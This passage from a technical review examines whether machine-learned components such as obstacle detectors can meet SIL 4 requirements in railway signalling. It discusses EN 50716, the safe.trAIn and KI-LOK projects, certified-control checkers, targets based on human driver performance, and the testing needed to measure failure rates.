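| For pictures of 64 × 64 pixels | 3.6% | 11.8% | 18.5% |
| For pictures of 48 × 48 pixels | 4.7% | 12.2% | 16.1% |

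Both networks do worst on the Chinese signs. Suppose that half the input signs are German and half are Chinese. The networks' overall error rates are then 11.0% and 10.4%, and if they failed independently, both would be wrong on about 1.1% of the signs. But even if their mistakes are unrelated within each country, the rate at which both are wrong is the product of their error rates for each country, averaged over the two countries, which is 1.6%. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for conventional programs. The true figure is probably higher, because some Chinese signs will be harder than others for both networks. The published rates cannot confirm this, since they do not show which signs each network got wrong.

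A supplier could find out how often networks fail together by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 networks. This would cost much less than the original because training the networks takes no extra programmers. However, showing that two networks almost never fail together would still take an enormous number of pictures, and a person would have to decide the right answer for each.

Two detectors are also harder to compare than two interlocking programs. An interlocking's output is either proceed or stop, but two detectors will draw slightly different boxes around the same person. Engineers commonly measure the overlap by dividing the area both boxes cover by the area at least one of them covers. For two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2, this gives 80/120, or 0.67, and someone has to decide whether that counts as agreement. The railway can avoid this decision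 by braking whenever either detector reports something, but it will then have the false alarms of both.

### Faulty specifications and uncertain sensors

Conventional specifications can also be wrong, as RATP's criticisms of the Météor documents and the failure on the Cambrian line showed. This makes the contrast with learned detectors less sharp, because in both cases people have to judge whether the software does what the railway needs.

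RATP's engineers had a written specification to criticise, and when they corrected a sentence in it, they corrected the basis of every later test and proof. Developers of a learned detector have no such text to correct, so if the detector misses someone in a wheelchair, they can add pictures of wheelchairs to its training data, but they still will not know whether it will detect someone on crutches.

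Another objection is that interlockings already depend on imperfect sensors. A track circuit can fail to detect a train, and the Flushing proof assumed this would not happen. A railway might therefore treat a camera and its neural network as one more sensor with a known miss rate.

Nobody proves that a track circuit will detect every train, but engineers can specify that it must report the section as occupied whenever the electrical resistance between the rails falls below a set value. They can test this by laying a resistor across the rails, and they know what may stop a train from making good contact, such as rust. For a learned detector, they can only count misses. By the formula for failure-free tests, it takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 10,000. A thousand pictures of the same person are much closer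 to one encounter than to a thousand. A railway could collect 30,000 separate encounters, but the result would hold only for obstacles and conditions like those in the test.

### Learned components that do have a specification

Some learned components have a good specification. One set of competition problems includes networks that predict where a record is stored in a database. The correct position of every record is known, so a tool can check that the prediction is never off by more than a stated amount. The top-scoring tool proved all 194 properties in this set, for networks with up to 37 million parameters.

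The aircraft networks are another example. They have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can write rules about the networks' advice using those inputs. The tools proved 139 of the 186 properties and found a counterexample for each of the other 47. A counterexample is also useful because it gives developers an exact situation in which the network breaks a rule.

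A signalling supplier could use the same approach for a network that replaces a table of braking distances. For every speed and slope, the network must never give a shorter distance than the table. Current tools should easily be able to verify this, because the network has only two inputs and the table is known. The supplier would still have to justify its trust in the tool. Many of these tools model exact arithmetic, while the computer on the train rounds numbers. Tools also make mistakes, and Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from one tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Such problems resemble those of the prover and translator for Line 14, and engineers know how to deal with them.

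### EN 50716 and its draft amendment

EN 50716 applies the same rule to the braking network and the obstacle detector. Its table of techniques for software architecture lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to SIL 4, so a supplier that uses them anyway has to justify the choice in writing. For software below SIL 1, the table has no recommendation for or against them.

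Clause C.3 of the standard gives four reasons, which it describes as problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can confidently be expected to solve:

1. The training data must be complete and accurate enough that an unrepresented situation is unlikely to occur in service.
2. Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they do not know what their tests have covered and cannot supplement them with other methods.
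3. It is hard to validate that the network "has learned the correct function".
4. Small changes to a picture can completely change the result, because the network relies on statistical correlations and not on causes.

The first and third reasons depend on the lack of a specification. According to the clause, machine learning is useful where nobody can fully specify the requirements in truth tables and Boolean logic. Both reasons are convincing for an obstacle detector but weak for a network that copies a known table. The second reason is overstated. The competition's tools analyse a network's parameters without running it on test pictures, and for small networks they can prove or disprove every property. The same tools address the fourth reason, but only for inputs close to particular pictures.

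In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment on artificial intelligence. Its foreword describes the new material as guidance and clarification, without new technical requirements. The draft keeps the "not recommended" marks and repeats the claim that nothing can supplement testing. It drops a 2023 sentence saying that only industries without rigorous software verification were building machine learning into their products. National standards bodies had until 26 June to respond. CENELEC does not seem to have adopted the amendment yet, and the draft's catalogue entry gives a publication date of 25 April 2027.

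The draft's most practical change would be to make clear that the table applies to functions that run in service, and not directly to support tools or to the production of source code and data. A supplier could then use a language model to help write the program for a SIL 4 interlocking, while a neural network that detects obstacles would remain "not recommended". One reason for the difference is that engineers can review, test and prove the interlocking program against the rule that no signal clears over unlocked points, however the program was written.

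## Proposals for learned components in safety-critical rail functions

Under EN 50716, a supplier can use a neural network in a SIL 4 function only if it justifies the choice in writing. The history of signalling software suggests four justifications. The supplier could follow a development process as strict as the one for interlockings, or make the SIL 4 claim only for conventional software that checks the network. It could also ask for a target based on the human driver instead of SIL 4, or measure how often the network fails. Researchers have explored all four, mostly for driverless trains.

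### A development process for machine learning

The argument from process takes the precedent at its word:

1. Railways accepted SIL 4 software because the supplier had followed a prescribed process, and not because anyone had measured its failure rate.
2. Engineers can write an equally strict process for machine learning, with controls on data, training and testing.
3. A railway may therefore accept a learned component that a supplier developed by such a process.

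From January 2022 to March 2025, sixteen companies, research institutions and standards bodies led by Siemens worked on an obstacle detector for a driverless regional train and tried to write a safety case for it, in the German project safe.trAIn. In the keynote talk *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) names five "pillars" of the safety case: the development process, redundancy, an understanding of why the detector gives its answers, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service.

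The project's process started from a list of 22 known weaknesses of machine learning, such as wrong labels and poor performance in rare situations. Engineers break each weakness down into goals for the particular train, then into checkable requirements. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), by Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, illustrates this with a network that marks which pixels in a camera picture belong to the track. To control wrong labels, for instance, a requirement might be that a second person relabels 1,000 pictures and disagrees with the original labels on no more than five.

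The five in this invented requirement is hard to justify because nobody can calculate how many more people the detector would miss if the limit were ten. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) acknowledge that the effect on the train's safety may be impossible to determine, so experts have to choose the limits. They found suitable methods for most of the 22 weaknesses, but the project could not show that it had four of them under control: the gap between synthetic and real pictures, rare situations, the network's uncertainty about its own answers, and gradual changes in the pictures a train takes in service.

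AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, is one of two more general guides that cover similar ground. It provides patterns for arguing from a system's safety goals to the evidence developers need at each stage of machine learning. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, applying it even to a pedestrian detector with very restricted operating conditions produced a huge argument, and it was unclear whether that argument was complete.

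ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI in safety-related systems generally. It recommends protective system architectures, training methods that make networks more robust, and monitoring in service. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom, describes the report as interim guidance until a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is ready.

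None of the three lets a supplier follow the process and claim a SIL, as EN 50716 does for conventional software:

| | What it provides | Integrity it claims |
|---|---|---|
| safe.trAIn | An example safety case for one obstacle detector | A target of one missed obstacle in 100, without a SIL |
| AMLAS | Patterns for a safety argument | None of its own, since the safety goals come from the system |
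| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on properties, risks and countermeasures | None, since the supplier must show for each case that the measures suffice for the SIL |

The last entry is based on Röhrig (2025), *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the assessment company TÜV Rheinland's final report on its part in safe.trAIn. Röhrig writes that the technology is too immature to match any package of measures to a particular SIL. TÜV Rheinland also assessed the project's example safety case. It found that the detector did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use, and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects, including the choice of limits and the size of the tests. However, Röhrig considers the method promising and thinks it mainly needs fuller and more precise execution. TÜV NORD, another assessor in the project, describes the safety case as largely limited to the questions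 that machine learning raises, so even a favourable assessment would not have covered a whole train.

The obvious objection is that the new process lacks two things the old one had. Reviewers could compare each design step with a specification, and engineers knew from decades of experience with relay interlockings what the specification should contain. Röhrig makes the first point from experience, arguing that developers can prevent mistakes in conventional software or find them by analysis, but can uncover a learned component's mistakes only by testing.

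Developers cannot always remove the dangerous malfunctions that testers find in a learned component, often because retraining the network would have unwanted side effects. The developers of Météor, by contrast, corrected every safety-critical anomaly before they released the final version. The safe.trAIn partners added a section, "Section 2½", to the standard safety report to cover the uncertainties of learned components, especially dangerous malfunctions that developers could not remove. The project did not examine the training tools, although an error in one of them can end up in the product. Suppliers that use B, on the other hand, can qualify the translator that produces their code.

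A defender of the process argument can fairly reply that experience has to start somewhere. Nobody had any experience with interlocking software when Ericsson's interlocking went into service at Gothenburg in 1978, and Short admits that the later pairing of techniques with SILs was expert opinion. But Ericsson's engineers knew what an interlocking must do and had written it down as equations. The need for experience is a good reason to use learned components where their mistakes do little harm, but it does not justify starting with them at SIL 4.

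The old process is also becoming harder to copy. Bearfield and colleagues point out that it assumes a single authority controls the design and follows a fixed sequence of steps, but suppliers now combine bought-in subsystems and develop software in short cycles. Developers of learned components move even further from that sequence because they expect to retrain the network throughout its life. According to Röhrig, the independent assessor's job also changes from checking compliance with rules to making an expert judgement about one particular system, and that judgement depends heavily on who the assessor is.

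### Conventional software that checks the network

A supplier can avoid making a SIL 4 claim for the network by having a small conventional program decide whether the train may carry out each action the network proposes. Only this program and the equipment it relies on then have to reach SIL 4. Elektra's safety bag is the precedent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) support the same general idea in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, where they argue that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

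A safety bag needs its own source of information, such as a record of which routes are locked. To check a camera-based system, it might need a second way of observing the track. Certified control, which Jackson and colleagues proposed for autonomous vehicles, avoids the need for a separate source. The network must output a certificate, meaning the part of its data that justifies its conclusion, and a simple checker tests whether the certificate meets stated criteria.

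Suppose a driverless train in a German shunting yard approaches a signal that consists of a white disc with a black bar. A horizontal bar means stop, and a bar that rises to the right allows the train to proceed. The network draws a box around the disc and reports "proceed". The box is its certificate. The checker cuts this part out of the picture, finds the outline of the bar with conventional image processing, and measures its angle. With invented tolerances, its rule could be:

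accept "proceed" ⇒ the box contains a white disc with one dark bar ∧ 30° ≤ angle of the bar ≤ 60°

If the signal actually shows stop, the checker measures an angle near 0° and rejects the report, so the train does not move. Engineers can write this rule because the railway prescribes the shape of the sign. The checker is small and always gives the same answer for the same picture, so engineers can review it, test it and perhaps prove it correct.

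If a person is lying on the track beyond the signal and the network fails to detect them, it draws no box, so the checker has nothing to examine. To detect the error, the checker would have to search the whole picture using a definition of a person in terms of pixels, which nobody can write. The claim that a box contains a proceed signal concerns one place, which the network has to identify, whereas the claim that there is no obstacle concerns every place in the picture, so no single box can justify it.

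In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) built a checker of the first kind. On generated pictures, it greatly reduced the share of false reports and rejected few correct ones, though they were unsure how well this would hold in other conditions. Their work was part of KI-LOK, a German project on certifying AI for trains. In the same project, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) combined the checker with a real network and a formal B model of a shunting yard and the train's control system, as described in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*.

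In each step of their simulation, the network analysed a picture from a video of the real track, chosen to match the train's position and the signals in the model. The B model then moved the train according to what the network had reported. In some runs the control system also had a map of the signals. It ignored signals reported anywhere else, and it stopped the train if the network reported none where the map showed one. Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination:

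| Map of signals | Reports that the checker examined | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | All except stop signals | 100% | 6.1 |
| No | All | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | None | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Yes | All | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect scores in the first two rows are not evidence of safety, because the network kept reporting stop signals that did not exist and the train stopped almost at once, before it got near a real signal. When the checker examined all reports, it rejected every false one, so the train could move, but more than a third of the runs became dangerous.

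The last row is more surprising, because adding the checker to the map made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to signals that changed. The network correctly reported "proceed", and the checker accepted it. When the signal went back to stop, the checker wrongly rejected the network's report of "stop". The map no longer protected the train at that point, so the train ran past the signal. When the checker did not check stop signals, the result was 80.4%, which could easily differ from 82.8% by chance in 500 runs. A checker should be able to reject only reports that let a train move, because rejecting a correct "stop" is a wrong-side failure.

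These percentages are not forecasts for a real railway, because the network was error-prone and something in the surroundings, such as a signal, changed in a quarter of all steps. But even with the map, about one run in six became dangerous. Signals are also an easy case, because a railway can map them and the control system can then detect when the network has missed one. This check doesn't work for people on the track, because a railway can't map in advance where they will be.

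The formal model has a related limit, because Gruteser and colleagues designed it to be safe if the network's perception is entirely correct. The proof for the Flushing line also relied on assumptions, but experts could confirm each one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned perception system's world model. The same problem makes Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel bound unhelpful when the network misses a person, because the bound requires a checker that can recognise the danger.

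Engineers can try requiring a certificate that the track is clear, rather than relying on the network to recognise obstacles. The checker might accept the certificate only if both rails are visible without a gap over the train's whole braking distance. Anything that hid a rail would then stop the train, whether or not the network recognised it. The train would also stop for snow and tall weeds, and it might still run over someone lying between the rails.

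Train speed also limits this idea. With a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train needs about 88 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 1,410 metres from 160 km/h. If the camera has 4,000 pixels across a 10-degree field of view, the top of a rail, which is about 7 centimetres wide, spans 18 pixels at 88 metres but only about one at 1,410 metres. On these figures, a checker for slow shunting seems feasible, but a fast regional train would need much better sensors.

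Conventional equipment can also reduce what the neural network has to detect. The German project AutomatedTrain runs its trains under ETCS, which keeps them apart. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Deutsche Bahn's digitalisation programme, therefore leaves collisions between trains out of the object detector's task. The neural network still has to detect people and fallen trees, so this approach protects the SIL 4 claim for every function except the obstacle detection that requires the network.

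### A target based on the driver

Drivers watch the track for obstacles today, and no SIL applies to them. They sometimes overlook an obstacle, and railways accept this. If a detector took over the task and overlooked no more obstacles than drivers do, people on the train and on the track would be no worse off. A SIL 4 requirement could keep out a detector even if it was safer than a driver.

In French practice, this standard of comparison is called the GAME principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) applies it to autonomous trains and treats automation as a direct transfer of the driver's tasks to the machine. The EU regulation on risk assessment offers a similar route. Tagiew and Balaji, of the research centre of Germany's Federal Railway Authority, explain in *Measuring Train Driver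 Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) that the regulation allows a simplified approval of computer vision if its functions and interfaces are "similar" to those of the driver it replaces.

The safe.trAIn project took this route. Zeller gives its safety target as "overall as good as driver", which the project translated into a 1% probability of missing an obstacle. The probability is per encounter rather than per hour because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. If a train met one every 10,000 hours (an invented figure), a detector with this miss rate would miss one every million hours. To miss one every 10⁸ hours, the upper edge of the SIL 4 band, it could miss only one obstacle in 10,000.

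Many comparisons between AI and SILs omit this conversion. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, for example, write that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, which falls short of the rates for any SIL. They are right that the gap is large, but its size depends on how often a train meets an obstacle. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) reports that no widely accepted measure connected railway safety requirements with the work of AI developers, and proposes a preliminary one for obstacle detection.

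Replacing the driver with a camera and software may change the legal position. Bearfield and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a "technical system" excludes human operators and their actions, but a camera and its software are clearly part of one. For technical systems, the EU regulation sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for failures that could directly kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ for failures that could directly kill at least one. With one obstacle every 10,000 hours, a detector could miss at most one in 100,000 obstacles under the first limit and one in 1,000 under the second.

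These limits do not rule out the comparison with the driver, because they belong to a separate route in the regulation, in which the applicant estimates the risk explicitly. An applicant who takes that route and meets the limits does not have to reduce the risk further. But a 1% target is ten times less demanding than the milder of the two limits, so the authority will want good evidence that the machine and the driver do the same job.

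*Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers assess collision risk, points out that after an object is found, someone must still decide whether it poses a risk. A track worker who has stepped aside and is watching the train needs a different response from a child chasing a ball towards the rails. Detecting both people is easier than judging the risk in each case. Tagiew and Balaji acknowledge that a machine replaces only a limited set of the driver's mental tasks.

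No one knows exactly how well drivers perform, either. Tagiew and Balaji found few published measurements, so they released 711 of their own from controlled experiments. They recorded reaction times and distances to the obstacle for different speeds, obstacle sizes, colour contrasts and train protection systems. This is an advance, but if each of the four factors had three settings, there would be about nine measurements per combination. Drivers may also pay closer attention in an experiment than at the end of a night shift.

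The origin of the 1% figure is also uncertain. Zeller attributes it to an earlier German study, ATO-Risk, and to further analysis. Röhrig reports that ATO-Risk's analysis of obstacle detection did not fully apply to safe.trAIn, partly because it lowered the safety requirement by relying on protective barriers that staff test periodically. That approach does not suit a detector whose failures are mainly systematic.

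A low average miss rate can also hide a dangerous pattern. If one in every hundred obstacles is a person lying on the track, a detector that misses all of these people and nothing else has a miss rate of 1%. Different drivers overlook different things, but every train with the same network will miss the same people. The natural remedy is a separate target for each important kind of obstacle. The safe.trAIn project made a start by distinguishing people on the track from heavy objects that endanger the passengers.

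With separate targets, there is a good case for comparing the detector with a driver. SIL 4 was a sensible requirement for interlockings because trains depend on them constantly, but an obstacle detector matters only when there is an obstacle and the train can still stop. The comparison does not establish that 1% is the right figure, nor does it justify relaxing the requirements for the brakes or ETCS, which Röhrig says remain under the existing standards.

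### Measured failure rates

A supplier that cannot argue that its network is probably fault-free has to show how often the network fails. Under Strigini and Povyakalo's bound, a program that is fault-free with probability 0.9 has at least a 97.4% chance of another failure-free period, but the guaranteed chance falls to 18% if that probability is 0.01. Without a specification, the supplier has little basis for claiming a high probability of fault-freeness, so nearly all the confidence has to come from counting failures.

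Some railway safety specialists already thought about conventional software in these terms. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is by Braband and Schäbe, who had earlier co-written a chapter on assigning a SIL to software from statistics. For a learned detector, the function's tolerable failure rate could include an explicit share for the network's mistakes, alongside the share for hardware. The old rule counts only random failures, so it would leave out the network's mistakes, which would probably cause most of the danger.

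A target based on driver performance takes a lot of testing to demonstrate, but is far easier to demonstrate than a SIL 4 rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of obstacles, testers need about 300 independent encounters without a miss, or about 475 with one miss. If the railway sets separate targets for twenty combinations of obstacle, weather and light, testers need about 6,000 encounters without a miss.

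Some of these encounters could come from ordinary service. Zeller and Schnitzer mention a "shadow mode", in which the detector runs on a train with a human driver but does not control it. If 500 trains each ran for 5,000 hours a year and met one obstacle every 10,000 hours, they would have 250 encounters a year in total. Collecting enough encounters for the overall 1% target would then take about 14 months, but collecting enough for all twenty combinations would take 24 years, even if they were equally common. If neither the driver nor the detector notices someone beside the track, the encounter goes unrecorded, and the miss rate looks lower than it is.

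Staged tests and simulations can fill gaps in the data, but then someone has to show that they represent real service. In safe.trAIn, missing test data delayed the example assessment so much that the partners extended the project by three months. Röhrig considers it problematic to apply the error rates from its tests to real operation, because the tests were limited and nobody could be sure they were representative.

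Redundant detectors could reduce the testing needed if their failures were independent. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which builds on earlier work by Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte, calculates the risk of a redundant design for driverless freight trains and relies on statistical independence between the channels. Under that assumption, three channels that each miss 10% of obstacles would all miss the same obstacle only 0.1% of the time. But if dense fog hides 2% of obstacles from all three, the combined miss rate is just over 2%, which is above the 1% target.

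Using different kinds of sensor makes it less likely that all channels will miss the same obstacle. The safe.trAIn design pairs a camera with laser scanners, and neural networks with a conventional detector. Röhrig found it unclear whether the combination performed better than its parts. Finding out requires testing the complete system and counting how often all channels miss the same obstacle.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing is not enough when a system needs very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how its critical components work. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. Their objection is decisive against any attempt to demonstrate a SIL 4 failure rate by testing a neural network, but it is weaker against a 1% target, which a well-designed test can demonstrate.

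Understanding still matters at 1%, because it helps testers decide what to test. Zeller describes an experiment on whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "human on the rails". The two concepts received the same score, which suggested that the network was responding to something they had in common, perhaps the rails. A tester who suspects this can try pictures of people in front of unusual track. But such methods can mislead. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that an explanation produced after training is only a representation of the network's reasoning. For a trustworthy explanation, they would use a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, but no one has suggested that a decision tree could find people in camera pictures.

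Retraining the network resets the count of encounters to zero, as a repair does for conventional software. The supplier can easily replay its recorded pictures to the new version. But if developers keep choosing whichever version does best on the same 6,000 recordings, they gradually fit the network to those recordings, and the results no longer predict how it will perform on others. A supplier that wants to use measured rates therefore needs fresh recordings for each release and can't release new versions often. This conflicts with the continuous updates that safe.trAIn's process provides for.

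### What railways had accepted by October 2026

No railway seems to have approved a learned component for a SIL 4 function. In September 2026 Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote that railways use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical. Their examples include predicting faults in track circuits and point machines, where maintenance staff can check the result before acting on it. They also found that laws and standards do not yet give clear guidance on how a safety-critical use of AI on the railway could comply.

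Consistent with this, Röhrig reported a year earlier that TÜV Rheinland knew of no detector that fully takes over the driver's task of looking for obstacles, and had heard of no significant progress elsewhere while safe.trAIn was running. Röhrig adds that EN 50716 seems to have strengthened the railway industry's reservations about machine learning. Driverless metros can run without a driver watching for obstacles because their tracks are closed. Main lines are open to people, animals and falling trees, and *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* describes fencing them off as economically unjustifiable.

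Trials have gone further than approvals. AutomatedTrain, a project whose nine partners include Deutsche Bahn and Siemens, equipped two prototype trains to drive themselves between stations and sidings. Weinbeer and Lehnert, who work for Deutsche Bahn's regional train company, say the project aims to test whether such runs are technically feasible and to demonstrate them. The trains carry no passengers and travel at no more than 40 km/h. According to Global Railway Review, Siemens Mobility's head of rail infrastructure said the project had shown that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. The partners also developed requirements and a common architecture as groundwork for standards and future approvals.
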